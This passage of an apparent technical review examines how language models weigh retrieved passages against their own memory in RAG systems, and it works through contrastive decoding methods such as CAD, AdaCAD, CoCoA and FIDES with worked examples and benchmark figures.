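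The strict instruction brought almost no benefit. Accuracy on true passages includes questions that the model couldn't answer alone, so better use of the text should have raised it. But the average difference between the two instructions was at most half a point in each of the three groups of models. A more direct test compared the instructions on 500 questions with two models of about eight billion parameters. The strict instruction raised false answers by 14.0 and 9.7 points on questions the models already knew. On questions they had got wrong, the change in how often a true passage corrected them was too small to distinguish from zero.

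This makes sense if models already use true text when they have no better answer, as GPT-4o usually did in ClashEval. The result also weakens the case for using false passages as stand-ins for future updates. If the extra compliance appears only with false text, these tests don't show how a model would treat a real update. However, two small models are weak evidence for that conclusion, and the comparison was with a soft instruction, not with Zhou's base template.

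A system can also push a model towards a document just by repeating it. In *Task Matters*, Sun and colleagues repeated a passage that contradicted the model's memory until it was as long as a version with added explanations. The repetition helped when the task was to answer from the passage, and it distracted models less than the explanations did when the task was to answer from memory. But when the prompt also contained a passage that agreed with the model's memory, and the right response was to report both views, repetition raised the share of remaining errors that gave only the repeated claim from 23.1% to 48.1%. Search results often contain pages that copy one another, so an ordinary RAG system may have the same effect by accident.

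### Is "Taiwan" the wrong answer?

A good defence of the opinion prompt is that the question is whom the United States fought in Bob's opinion. Bob said Taiwan, so "Taiwan" is the true answer and "Germany" would misreport him. The same applies to a question that ends "based on the given text". On this view, the model reports a claim without accepting it, as a pupil does in a reading test about a made-up country, so its answers should not be counted as errors.

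Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, gave eight models and model variants 200 factual questions, each with a document that named a plausible wrong answer. When told to answer only from the document, the models gave its answer 95% to 99% of the time and never gave the true one. It would be odd to count these answers as failures, because the models were following the instruction. The answers also don't show what the models would have said if asked for the truth.

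The defence doesn't cover all of Zhou's results. With the base wording, the question is about the war, and GPT-3.5 still gave the false name 59.0% of the time. Counterfactual demonstrations raised that to 86.9% without mentioning Bob or the text. Although the demonstrations arguably define the task as copying from the passage, a person reading only the last question and its answer would see a wrong answer to a question about history.

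Even where the defence does hold, it covers only the exchange between the software and the model. In a RAG system there is also a user, who asked something else:

1. The user asks whom the United States fought in the First World War.
2. The search step returns a page that says Taiwan.
3. The software presents the page as Bob's statement and adds "in Bob's opinion" to the question.
4. The model answers "Taiwan", which is true of Bob.
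5. The software displays "Taiwan" beneath the user's original question.

The error appears at step five. The search step found a relevant page and the model read it correctly, but the software changed the question before passing it to the model and didn't adjust the answer to match. The user has never heard of Bob, so they take "Taiwan" as a statement about the war. The same omission would be harmless for a question about what a contract or a draft says, because the user already has the document in mind.

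Zhou's set-up makes this loss of attribution likely. In the released code, each demonstration asks for Bob's opinion and then gives a bare name as the answer, so a model that imitates the examples leaves Bob out. The figures above count any answer that contains the name, so "Bob thinks it was Taiwan" and "Taiwan" score the same, and an answer that names both Taiwan and Germany counts once for each. A second score in the code requires an exact match with the name, so "Bob thinks it was Taiwan" would fail. These scores don't show how often GPT-3.5 would have kept the attribution without such examples.

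*Task Matters* includes an example of what a user might see without it. The question was whether you can treat a toothache at home without a dentist. The passage said yes, and recommended polishing off the decay with sandpaper and putting a few drops of motor oil on the tooth. The model repeated this advice as fact, without mentioning the passage. GPT-4o, acting as the grader, marked the answer incorrect because it was dangerous. Sun and colleagues count this as a grading failure because the task was to answer from the passage. They may be right about the grading, but GPT-4o's standard would serve someone with a toothache better.

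Other signals that might warn the user can mislead in the same way. Jeripity Venkata also asked the models to rate their confidence from 1 to 5, and in the document-only condition he treats the rating as confidence in the document. If an application shows a 4 next to an answer without the instruction that produced it, the user will read the 4 as confidence that the answer is true.

The model's written reasoning may not show much about where its answer came from either. Jeripity Venkata compared cases in which the same model gave opposite answers to the same question, after removing phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge". The reasoning scored 0.784 for similarity when the answers were opposite and 0.817 when they agreed, while unrelated reasoning scored 0.140. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, gave the same facts about the Japanese astronomer Tsutomu Seki whether or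 not it followed a document that called him a politician. However, the removed phrases are the ones that tell a reader where the answer came from.

The obvious fix is to keep those phrases in the answer. *Know Or Not* (2025), a software library for testing whether models stay within a given set of facts, adapts Zhou's opinion prompt to do this. Its prompt tells the model to word the answer as what the person would say or believe, and to cite the number of the fact it relies on. With the First World War passage, the user would get something like "According to this source, the United States fought Taiwan", with a reference to check. If the text contains no relevant opinion, the prompt tells the model to say that it doesn't know, but the model must then recognise when text is irrelevant, which is a separate problem.

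That sentence is true even though the page is false. Readers who know any history will see at once that something is wrong with the source, but others will probably still believe there was a war with Taiwan unless they follow the reference and find a better page.

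## How does contrastive decoding make a model follow retrieved text?

Contrastive decoding compares the model's predictions with and without the retrieved text, then favours the words that the text made more likely. Researchers had already used such comparisons for other purposes, such as comparing a large model's predictions with a small one's to improve the large model's writing. Shi and colleagues applied the idea to supplied documents in 2023 as context-aware decoding (CAD), and most later methods modify their formula.

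### How a model picks the next word

At each step of an answer, a language model gives every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

probability of a token = e^(its logit) ÷ sum of e^(logit) over all tokens

Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token.

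For example, a model might be asked how many World Cups Argentina has won and given a correct page that lists its wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022. The table gives made-up probabilities for the first word of the answer.

| Token | Without the page (M) | With the page (T) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| two | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| three | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| everything else | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The page more than doubles the probability of "three", but "two" is still ahead, so greedy decoding gives the outdated answer.

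### Subtracting memory from the prediction

CAD runs the model twice for each token. One run sees the page, the question and the answer so far, and the other sees only the question and the answer so far. The run without the page stands in for the model's memory. CAD then scores each token as

T × (T ÷ M)^a

The ratio T ÷ M is above 1 if the page made a token more likely and below 1 if it made the token less likely. The number *a* sets how much weight the ratio gets, and *a* = 0 gives ordinary decoding.

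Taking logarithms turns the score into (1 + *a*) × log T − *a* × log M. Within each run, the logarithm of a token's probability is its logit minus a number that is the same for every token. Softmax ignores such shared numbers, so the software can work with the logits directly:

new logit = (1 + *a*) × logit with the text − *a* × logit without the text

At *a* = 1, "two" scores 0.50 × 0.50 ÷ 0.70 = 0.36 and "three" scores 0.45 × 0.45 ÷ 0.20 = 1.01. The odds are now about 2.8 to 1 for "three", the right answer that greedy decoding missed. Any *a* above about 0.09 would have scored "three" higher than "two". The software then adds the chosen token to both inputs and runs the model once on each to choose the next token.

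The ratio can also give a high score to a token that was unlikely in both runs. Suppose the page mentions 1978, which raises the probability of "1978" from 0.0001 to 0.01. Its score at *a* = 1 is 0.01 × 0.01 ÷ 0.0001 = 1.00, almost level with "three", although its probability is only 1% even with the page. If the page raised that probability slightly more, CAD would answer "1978" when asked for a number of titles.

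### CAD's results in 2023

Shi and colleagues tested CAD on altered and unaltered Natural Questions passages, using *a* = 1. They measured exact match, the percentage of answers identical to the expected one.

| Model | NQ-Swap, greedy | NQ-Swap, CAD | Unaltered, greedy | Unaltered, CAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-30B | 9.6 | 37.7 | 23.8 | 34.0 |
| FLAN-T5 11B | 73.0 | 77.1 | 85.5 | 82.5 |

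The expected answers on NQ-Swap are randomly substituted names, so LLaMA's 28-point gain there also means it gave more false answers. Its 10-point gain on unaltered passages is better evidence that CAD can help a user.

Google's instruction-tuned FLAN-T5 scored 3 points lower with CAD on the unaltered passages. Shi and colleagues attribute the loss to the model's training, which had included Natural Questions. FLAN-T5 was also already good at answering from these passages, so CAD had fewer errors to correct and more chances to make right answers wrong.

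In another of the paper's tests, the model had to finish a proverb with an unusual word, for example to end "Better late than" with "early". CAD raised LLaMA-30B's score from 25.8% to 50.6%. Following the text was right in this test because the text was an instruction, not a false document.

Later tests on newer models showed much larger losses. In *AdaCAD*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024) ran CAD with *a* = 1 on Llama 3 8B. The model's score on NQ-Swap rose from 47.8% to 77.9%, but on TriviaQA, with unaltered passages, it fell from 85.7% to 40.2%. Tuning *a* separately for each dataset, which gave best values of 0.25 or 0.5, reduced the losses, but CAD still scored below greedy decoding on all five datasets of unaltered questions.

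### What goes wrong when text and memory agree

CAD magnifies any shift in probabilities that the passage causes, whether or not the shift is relevant to the answer. The scores stay the same only if both runs give the same probabilities, which makes T ÷ M equal to 1 for every token. In practice, adding a passage always shifts the probabilities somewhat, so CAD changes the scores even when the passage adds nothing useful.

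In their AdaCAD experiments, Wang and colleagues measured how much CAD reordered the top 20 tokens, using a rank correlation in which 1 means no reordering. The correlation was 0.56 on NQ-Swap and 0.57 on passages that agreed with the model, so CAD reordered the tokens about as much when there was no conflict to resolve. Asked how many steps the CN Tower has, Llama 3 70B with CAD replied that Brendan Keenoy had climbed the stairs in 7 minutes and 52 seconds, which was in the passage but didn't answer the question.

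Three methods published in 2024 and 2025 try to limit this damage by changing when or how strongly the contrast applies.

#### COIECD: contrast for some tokens only

Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint*, proposed COIECD, which sorts the candidate tokens at each step into conflicting and non-conflicting ones. For each candidate, they take −log T, a measure of how surprising the token is given the text. From this they subtract the entropy of the prediction without the text, which is the average surprise to expect from memory. A candidate far from that average counts as conflicting. The scores are then

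- conflicting: log T + *a* × (log T − log M)
- non-conflicting: log M + *a* × (log T − log M)

At *a* = 1, the setting they used, the non-conflicting score reduces to log T, the score used in ordinary decoding with the text. The conflicting score is the same as CAD's.

The test for a conflict, as printed, is simpler than this description suggests. The entropy is the same for every candidate token, and Yuan and colleagues pass the differences through a softmax, which is unaffected by adding or subtracting the same number from every input. The test therefore doesn't depend on the model's memory. At the default setting, it checks whether any other token has more than a quarter of the top token's probability with the text. If so, COIECD applies CAD to the top token and all those tokens. Otherwise it decodes normally, except for some tokens with almost no chance of being selected.

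In the Argentina example, "two" and "three" have similar probabilities, so COIECD gives the same 2.8 to 1 ratio as CAD. The probability of "1978" is too low to qualify, which removes the risk of answering with a year. But suppose the model were more confident from memory, giving 0.95 to "two" and 0.01 to "three", and the page changed these to 0.80 and 0.15. CAD would switch to "three", while COIECD would keep "two" because no other answer would be close enough in probability.

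Yuan and colleagues also tested COIECD on real Natural Questions passages, sorted by whether they conflicted with Llama 2 13B's stored knowledge. On the conflicting passages, COIECD raised exact match from 38.5% to 39.9%, slightly less than CAD's 40.5%. On the others, it scored 72.4%, close to ordinary decoding's 73.1% and well above CAD's 67.5%. COIECD avoided most of CAD's losses on the non-conflicting passages, but both methods gained two points or less on the conflicting ones.

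#### AdaCAD: a new weight for every token

AdaCAD keeps CAD's formula and recalculates *a* at each step:

*a* = JSD(prediction without the text, prediction with the text)

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It is the mean of their distances from their average. It is 0 when the predictions are identical and 1 when they have no tokens in common. The contrast therefore gets stronger as the predictions diverge, and a small disagreement leaves decoding almost unchanged.

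In the Argentina example, this caution would make AdaCAD narrowly keep the outdated "two" if "everything else" is a single token. The divergence would then be only about 0.05, below the 0.09 needed to put "three" ahead.

Across four models and six datasets, AdaCAD scored an average of 2.4 points higher than greedy decoding. Most of that gain came from NQ-Swap, where the expected answer is false. Without NQ-Swap, the average gain is about 0.2 points, and both Llama 3 models did slightly worse than with greedy decoding. AdaCAD recovered most of the performance that CAD lost, but these results give little reason to prefer it to greedy decoding when the passages are accurate.

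#### CoCoA: a blend of the two predictions

Khandelwal, Gupta and Agrawal (2025), in *CoCoA*, argued that the Jensen–Shannon divergence misses subtle conflicts. They replaced it with three signals:

- *D*, the Rényi divergence, another measure of distance between predictions, which they set to give more weight to unlikely tokens
- *G*, the entropy without the text minus the entropy with it, which is positive if the text made the model more certain
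- *m*, the gap between the two highest probabilities with the text, which is large if the model has a clear favourite

With the default settings, and leaving out a negligible constant, the signals combine as follows. The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

- conflict score: *s* = sigmoid(*D* + *G*)
- weight on the text: *w* = sigmoid(5 × log *m* + log((1 − *s*) ÷ *s*))
- score of each token: T^*w* × M^(1 − *w*)

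The formula printed by Khandelwal and colleagues doesn't match their description of it. They write that a high conflict score, *s*, pushes *w* towards 1, which favours the retrieved text. But log((1 − *s*) ÷ *s*) falls as *s* rises, which lowers *w* and so favours the model's memory.

The formula also could not produce "three" in the Argentina example with any value of *w*. Both runs put "two" ahead of "three", and no blend of two predictions can reverse an order on which they agree. Wherever Llama 3 70B had kept the true name in NQ-Swap despite the passage, both runs presumably favoured that name, so it is hard to see how the formula could have raised the model's score from 55.7% to 88.3%, as the paper reports.

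Jiang and colleagues found that the public code instead fixes *w* at 0.5 and adds a separate contrast between the two runs, which together amount to CAD with *a* = 0.5. That doesn't explain the published scores either. On TabMWP, a set of maths questions about tables, CAD with *a* = 0.5 scored 46.9% with Llama 3 8B in the AdaCAD experiments, while Khandelwal and colleagues report 62.8% for CoCoA.

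The table shows what each rule does with the Argentina example.

| Method | Weight | Odds of "three" against "two" | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy decoding | None | 0.90 to 1 | Two |
| CAD | *a* = 1 | 2.8 to 1 | Three |
| COIECD | *a* = 1 | 2.8 to 1 | Three |
| AdaCAD | *a* ≈ 0.05 | 0.96 to 1 | Two |
| CoCoA, printed formula | *w* ≈ 0 | 0.29 to 1 | Two |
| CoCoA, public code | Same as CAD at *a* = 0.5 | 1.6 to 1 | Three |

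### Scores with and without a conflict

Wang and colleagues built NQ-Synth as a counterpart to NQ-Swap to separate the two situations. They asked Llama 3 70B each question without a passage, then wrote its answer into the passage so that the text agreed with the model's memory. These answers can be false. For example, one passage credits the children's book *We're Going on a Bear Hunt* to Brian Urlacher, whom the model had named as the author, instead of Michael Rosen. Khandelwal and colleagues later added CoCoA to the comparison.

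| Method | NQ-Swap (conflict) | NQ-Synth (no conflict) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy decoding | 51.6% | 88.2% |
| CAD | 79.6% | 64.0% |
| COIECD | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| AdaCAD | 62.8% | 86.4% |
| CoCoA | 80.8% | 86.6% |

No method beat greedy decoding when text and memory agreed. The most any of them achieved was to lose less than CAD.

CoCoA looks best in this table, but Jiang and colleagues later found that both CoCoA and CAD scored below greedy decoding in every test. They tested four base models on four standard question sets, using passages or tables that held the needed information. With Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, greedy decoding scored 54.4%, AdaCAD 51.3%, CoCoA 39.0% and CAD 18.6%. Exact match overstates some of these losses because it also marks a correct answer wrong if it runs on too long.

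### Signals from inside the model

FIDES, which Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *FIDES*, introduced, starts from the observation that conflict is concentrated in a few tokens. In "Argentina has won three World Cups", the contrast matters for "three" and hardly at all for "has". They present the weight per token as a departure from AdaCAD, but AdaCAD also sets a weight per token. What FIDES adds is information from the model's internal layers:

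- Opposition is the Jensen–Shannon divergence that AdaCAD uses.
- Shift is the average distance between the model's internal states in the two runs, across all layers.
- Noise is the difference between the prediction read off halfway through the model and the final one, in the run with the text.

The weight in CAD's formula becomes

*a* = the larger of 0.1 and 1.5 × (0.5 × Opposition + 0.3 × Shift + 0.2 × Noise)

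Given the range of each signal, *a* can't exceed about 0.9. With Llama 3 8B on NQ-Swap, Yu and colleagues report that *a* averages 0.84 on answer tokens and 0.25 on function words such as "the". This pattern supports their idea, but the 0.84 doesn't quite fit the formula, because with the average Opposition and Shift they list for answer tokens, *a* could average at most 0.77.

On trivia questions with altered passages, FIDES raised the share of Llama 3 8B's answers that followed the text from 70.5% to 89.3%. For example, one passage gives helium the atomic number 1, and the score counts "helium" as correct. The prompt did tell the model to use only the references. On unaltered Natural Questions passages, where following the text is right, FIDES raised the share from 82.2% to 91.3%, while CAD lowered it to 79.4%. CAD's weight in that comparison was 1.5, higher than the 1 that Shi and colleagues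 used, which probably made CAD look worse.

Yu and colleagues write that their method, FIDES, doesn't check whether the evidence is correct, and that it "can faithfully follow wrong evidence" when the search step errs or someone has tampered with a document.

### A bonus for words in the passage

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Fidelity Boosting*, don't subtract memory at all. They borrowed a technique from watermarking, in which software slightly favours certain words so that a detector can later recognise the text as machine-written. Context-Fidelity Boosting (CFB) favours the tokens that appear in the passage:

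new logit = logit with the text + bonus, if the token is in the passage

The simplest version uses a fixed bonus. Another sets it once per question, with a larger bonus the more the passage changed the model's first prediction. The most elaborate version also gives larger bonuses to passage tokens that receive more of the model's attention or are closer in meaning to the passage.

CFB boosts tokens that appear in the passage, whether or not they are the answer, and it can miss an answer that the passage doesn't state word for word. For example, the page about Argentina lists 1978, 1986 and 2022. CFB would boost those years, but it wouldn't boost the answer, "three", unless that word also appears on the page.

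With Llama 3 8B, the most elaborate version of CFB scored 73.4% on NQ-Synth, ahead of CAD's 66.8% and AdaCAD's 48.4%. On NQ-Swap it scored 32.4%, against 58.5% for CAD and 86.5% for AdaCAD. Zhang and colleagues conclude that CFB suits passages that support what the model knows, and that subtracting memory works better when the two conflict. The low score on NQ-Swap may also mean that CFB led the model to accept false text less often. But the score doesn't show how many of the other answers were true, and the comparison doesn't include ordinary decoding.

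### A conflict doesn't show which source is right

AdaCAD's weight is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's predictions with and without the text. This measure is symmetric, so exchanging the two predictions gives the same weight. A large weight means that the text changed the prediction a lot, which happens in both correction and resistance cases. In the Argentina example, if the model's memory favoured "three" and a page from 2018 supported "two", the probabilities could be the same but with the two words exchanged. CAD would then favour "two" by 2.8 to 1.

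The extra signals in FIDES don't solve this. They come from the same two runs of the same model, and they measure how much the page changed the model's processing or how unsettled its predictions were. None of them uses the page's date, its author or other sources.

Jiang and colleagues tested whether simple signals could distinguish correction cases from resistance cases. Checking whether the two runs had different leading tokens did barely better than chance. Checking for a large Jensen–Shannon divergence did somewhat better, and comparing the model's confidence in each run did better still. Some newer methods use this confidence comparison to decide when to move back towards memory.

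### Access and running costs

All these methods need the model's scores for every token, or at least the highest-scoring ones, before the next token is chosen. Anyone running an open-weight model can get these scores. Wang et al., Khandelwal et al. and Jiang et al. note that commercial services such as GPT-4's often return only the finished text, which rules the methods out for many developers. FIDES also needs the model's internal states, and the most elaborate version of CFB needs its attention values.

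Running the model a second time roughly doubles the computing time. Yu and colleagues timed Llama 3 8B at 31.4 milliseconds per token for ordinary RAG, 59.6 for CAD, 61.2 for AdaCAD and 64.5 for FIDES. Nearly all the extra time comes from the second run, so a more elaborate formula adds little.

CFB takes less computation than CAD because a fixed bonus needs no run without the text, and the other versions need only one, at the start of the answer. Zhang and colleagues estimate that CAD adds about 0.001% to the model's own calculations. That figure can't include CAD's second run, so the measured times are a better guide to the delay a user would notice.

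## Why does contrastive decoding amplify false text as well as true text?

Contrastive decoding strengthens whatever effect a document has on a model's predictions. If a document moves the model part of the way towards the answer it supports, the contrast can move it the rest of the way, whether the document is true or false. Jiang and colleagues expressed most of these decoders in a single formula, which we can use to work out when a false document will change a right answer to a wrong one.

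### One formula for most of the decoders

The formula compares two tokens at a time by their log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. Log-odds are positive if the model prefers the first token, negative if it prefers the second, and zero if the two are tied. For any two tokens,

log-odds = (1 − *t*) × log-odds from memory + *t* × log-odds with the text

The run without the text again stands in for memory. The decoders differ only in their choice of *t*.

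| Value of *t* | Method |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | Greedy decoding without the text |
| Between 0 and 1 | A blend of the two predictions |
| 1 | Greedy decoding with the text |
| 1 or 2, depending on the token | COIECD at *a* = 1 |
| Between 1 and 2 | AdaCAD |
| 1.5 | CoCoA's public code |
| 1 + *a* | CAD |

Using values of *t* between 0 and 1 is called interpolation, and the result always lies between the predictions made with and without the text. Using values above 1 is called extrapolation, and the result goes past the prediction with the text, further from the prediction from memory. Jiang and colleagues proved that interpolation gives the prediction closest to the one from memory among all those within a set distance of the one with the text. They also proved that extrapolation gives the prediction that best combines closeness to the one with the text and distance from the one from memory.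 At *t* = 2, which is CAD with *a* = 1, distance from memory counts half as much as closeness to the text.

Rearranging the formula makes the effect easier to see:

log-odds = log-odds from memory + *t* × (log-odds with the text − log-odds from memory)

The part in brackets is the shift the document causes. Greedy decoding adds this shift to memory once, while CAD with *a* = 1 adds it twice, as if the model had read a second, equally persuasive document. The formula does not depend on whether the document is true, so it amplifies the shift from a false document in the same way.

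### Paris or Lyon?

Suppose someone asks for the capital of France and the search step returns a page that says Lyon. The probabilities below are made up.

| Token | From memory | With the false page |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paris | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Lyon | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| everything else | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The page lowers the model's probability for Paris from 0.90 to 0.60 and raises Lyon's from 0.05 to 0.35. Paris is still ahead, so greedy decoding gives the right answer. At *a* = 1, CAD scores Paris at 0.60 × 0.60 ÷ 0.90 = 0.40 and Lyon at 0.35 × 0.35 ÷ 0.05 = 2.45. When these scores are normalized over the two answers, Lyon has 86% of the probability, so CAD gives the wrong answer.

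| *t* | Method | Paris's share | Lyon's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | No text | 95% | 5% |
| 0.5 | Equal blend | 85% | 15% |
| 1 | Greedy decoding | 63% | 37% |
| 1.5 | CAD, *a* = 0.5 | 35% | 65% |
| 2 | CAD, *a* = 1 | 14% | 86% |

The value of *t* at which the two tokens tie is the reversal threshold:

threshold = log-odds from memory ÷ (log-odds from memory − log-odds with the text)

Here it is 2.89 ÷ (2.89 − 0.54) = 1.23, so CAD answers "Lyon" at any *a* above 0.23.

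Jiang and colleagues ran a version of this test on four models. All four answered "Paris" without a document but "Lyon" when given a misleading page about Lyon, even under greedy decoding. The threshold in those cases was below 1 because the page had already changed the model's first choice. The contrastive methods gave the same wrong answer. The same happened when false pages named John Adams as the first US president and Raphael as the painter of the Mona Lisa.

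### When does CAD change the answer?

Take the log-odds of the answer in memory against the answer in the text. Greedy decoding switches to the text's answer if these log-odds fall below zero once the model sees the page. CAD switches sooner, if

log-odds with the text < *a* ÷ (1 + *a*) × log-odds from memory

At *a* = 1, the log-odds with the text only have to fall below half of those from memory, and at *a* = 0.5, below a third. In the Paris example, 0.54 is well below half of 2.89.

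CAD makes useful corrections under the same condition. In the Argentina example, the model's log-odds from memory alone were 1.25 for the outdated "two" over "three". The correct page cut this to 0.11, less than half the original value, so CAD switched to "three".

A smaller *a*, such as 0.15, would get both examples right, but only because the false page about Lyon is less persuasive than the true page about Argentina. If we swapped the two sets of probabilities, the same *a* would get both wrong.

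CAD can therefore change the model's choice between two answers only if the text shifted the model's preference without changing which answer it ranked first. Jiang and colleagues' formal definitions of correction and resistance exclude these cases because they assume that the text has already changed the first choice. A false page like the one in the Paris example, which leaves the true answer slightly ahead, fits their definition of agreement. They write that any reversal in agreement cases lies "far in the extrapolation regime", but the Paris example reverses at 1.23. The threshold approaches 1 as the text brings the two answers closer to a tie.

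*Accept or Repair* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of such a switch. An altered passage said that most of Ireland seceded from the United Kingdom in 1971. Asked when Ireland gained independence, Qwen3 8B answered "1922" with ordinary decoding and "1971" with CAD. The test counted "1971" as correct because it measured faithfulness to the passage.

### Can a strong memory make things worse?

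In the Paris example, the more probable the model finds the right answer from memory, the more CAD lowers that answer's score. The table keeps the probabilities with the false page at 0.60 for Paris and 0.35 for Lyon, and varies only the probabilities from memory.

| Paris from memory | Lyon from memory | Greedy answer | CAD answer, *a* = 1 | Lyon's share with CAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
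| 0.60 | 0.30 | Paris | Paris | 40% |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | Paris | Lyon | 86% |
| 0.99 | 0.001 | Paris | Lyon | 99.7% |

CAD outputs "Lyon" whenever the model's odds for Paris over Lyon from memory alone exceed about 2.9 to 1. The higher those odds, the further the page must have moved the model to reach the same probabilities of 0.60 and 0.35, and CAD doubles that movement.

In practice, the probabilities with the text don't stay fixed, because a model usually resists a page better when its memory is firm. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) found that when the task explicitly involved both text and memory, a Llama model followed the text 84.6% of the time for the facts it was least certain of and 53.8% for those it was most certain of. If a page always lowered the log-odds of the right answer by the same amount, a stronger memory would protect that answer under CAD too, but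 it would need to be twice as strong as under greedy decoding. The penalty therefore applies to pages persuasive enough to offset the stronger memory.

Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern with true passages. They grouped answers that appeared in the passage by the probability the model gave each one without the passage. CAD lowered the scores more in the groups where that probability was higher. For example, a passage said that the University of Connecticut's women's basketball team had the two longest winning streaks, the longest being 111 games. Qwen3 8B correctly answered "111" to a question about the streak, but with CAD it answered "two".

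The formula can explain such errors. If a model gives an answer a probability of 0.95 from memory, a passage can raise that probability by at most about 5%, but it can make an unlikely word from its text many times more probable. The passage was true, so "two" is a misreading, not a case of accepting false text.

### Sorting questions by what each model knows

Jiang and colleagues built TriState-Bench to measure these effects separately, so it first checks what each model knows.

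The full dataset has 6,471 facts, built from names of people, places and scientific terms in DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia. The names span different periods, professions, continents and fields so that they aren't all famous. For each name, a language model turned evidence from a web search into a fact with three differently worded questions. Each fact also has two passages, one correct and one in which another name of the same type replaces the answer.

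Each model then answered all three versions of the question without a passage, once with greedy decoding and several times with some randomness. Jiang and colleagues counted a fact as known if the model reliably answered all three correctly, and as unknown if it reliably missed all three. They dropped the other facts.

| Case | Fact | Passage | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correction | Unknown | Correct | A passage credits Cecilia Payne-Gaposchkin with finding that stars are mostly hydrogen and helium |
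| Resistance | Known | Altered | A passage names John Adams as the first US president |
| Agreement | Known | Correct | A passage names George Washington as the first US president |

The same fact can be a correction case for one model and a resistance case for another. The agreement and resistance cases use the same questions, so a difference between their scores can't be due to question difficulty.

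### How do existing decoders score?

The table shows the percentage of exact matches with the true answer for four base models, with 400 questions per case.

| Model | Resistance, greedy | Resistance, CAD | Correction, greedy | Correction, CAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.50 | 0.75 | 59.50 | 21.75 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.25 | 0.25 | 91.25 | 70.50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.00 | 0.25 | 89.50 | 25.75 |
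| Llama 2 13B | 1.75 | 0.50 | 86.50 | 66.00 |

On resistance cases, COIECD, AdaCAD and CoCoA scored between 0.25% and 3.25%, and none of them beat greedy decoding on any of the four models.

With a false passage in the prompt, greedy decoding gave the true answer to only 50 of 1,600 resistance questions, and CAD reduced this to 7. Nearly all the loss of true answers came from the false passage itself, before CAD applied any contrast.

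One likely reason is that the prompt told the models to answer "using only the references" that followed. A model that answers "John Adams" has obeyed this instruction, so these scores understate how well the models would resist false text under a more neutral prompt. The scores are also too low for CAD to reduce them much further, which makes it hard to measure how much harm CAD can do.

More surprisingly, CAD lowered every model's correction score, even though it is supposed to help when the text is right and the model's memory is wrong. Shi and colleagues found a large gain on NQ-Swap with LLaMA-30B, but that model rarely followed the text without CAD, so CAD had many answers to change. The models in TriState-Bench already gave the text's answer in most correction cases, so CAD had less room to improve them.

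Jiang and colleagues ran their main comparison at *a* = 1. This setting is strong but fair, because Shi and colleagues had chosen it for knowledge conflicts, while recommending 0.5 for summaries. With *a* = 0.25, the losses on correction cases were much smaller for Mistral (0.5 points) and Llama 2 (1.25 points), but they were still 12 points for Qwen2.5 and 15 for Llama 3. CAD did not beat greedy decoding on correction cases at any of the four strengths tested.

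Lee and colleagues picked CAD's strength on a separate set of questions before testing it on six newer models. CAD raised the average score by 7.8 points on altered passages and lowered it by 2.1 points on ordinary ones. As before, a higher score on altered passages means that the models gave more false answers, or at least answers closer to the false ones.

### From memory to text in small steps

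Jiang and colleagues also varied *t* from 0, where the model ignores the passage, to 2. The table shows exact-match percentages for Llama 3 8B.

| *t* | Correction | Resistance | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.00 | 91.50 | 91.00 |
| 0.25 | 10.50 | 71.00 | 92.50 |
| 0.5 | 40.75 | 42.50 | 89.25 |
| 0.75 | 70.50 | 17.75 | 81.75 |
| 1 | 59.50 | 4.50 | 64.75 |
| 1.5 | 33.00 | 1.00 | 30.50 |
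| 2 | 21.75 | 0.75 | 21.25 |

As *t* increases from 0 to 0.75, correction rises from 2% to about 71% while resistance falls from about 92% to 18%. Each question has its own reversal threshold, the value of *t* at which the answer switches from memory's to the text's, so raising *t* switches more answers. Whether a switch corrects an error or creates one depends only on which source was right.

The other models follow the same pattern, though some switch more abruptly. Most thresholds for the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B are close to 0.5. Over the same range, its correction score rises from 0% to 92% and its resistance score falls from 82% to 5%.

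The choice between memory and text can't explain the whole table. Llama 3's correction score is higher at 0.75 than at 1, but memory is wrong in every correction case, so giving it more weight shouldn't help. Agreement scores fall steadily above 0.25, although memory and text support the same answer in agreement cases. Both patterns make more sense if something other than the choice of answer is going wrong.

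### Answers that run on or stop too early

A language model ends its answer by generating a special stop token, and the formula applies to that token like any other. Suppose the model has just written the right answer, "Sudan". The probabilities of stopping and continuing might be as follows.

| Next step | From memory | With the page | CAD score, *a* = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
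| Continue | 0.20 | 0.45 | 1.01 |

Greedy decoding stops, but CAD makes continuing about 2.7 times as likely as stopping, because the page raised the probability of continuing. If a page raises the probability of stopping, CAD can cut an answer short.

Jiang and colleagues found both problems. When asked which country has the most pyramids, Llama 3 8B answered "Sudan" at *t* = 0.75. At *t* = 2, it copied a sentence from the page, including an estimate of the number of pyramids. Qwen2.5 7B stopped too soon, shortening "Greenland shark" to "Greenland" and "Alexander Fleming" to "Alexander". Mistral 7B often produced strings of underscores or scraps of web pages, such as a copyright notice, because the contrast can also favour tokens that are extremely unlikely when the model answers from memory.

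Exact match counts all of these as errors, so in many of the correction cases behind CAD's 38-point loss with Llama 3, the model may have given the right name and then kept writing. The loss doesn't mean that the model reverted to a wrong memorized answer in 38% of correction cases. Some of the true answers that CAD lost on resistance cases may also have appeared inside a longer sentence.

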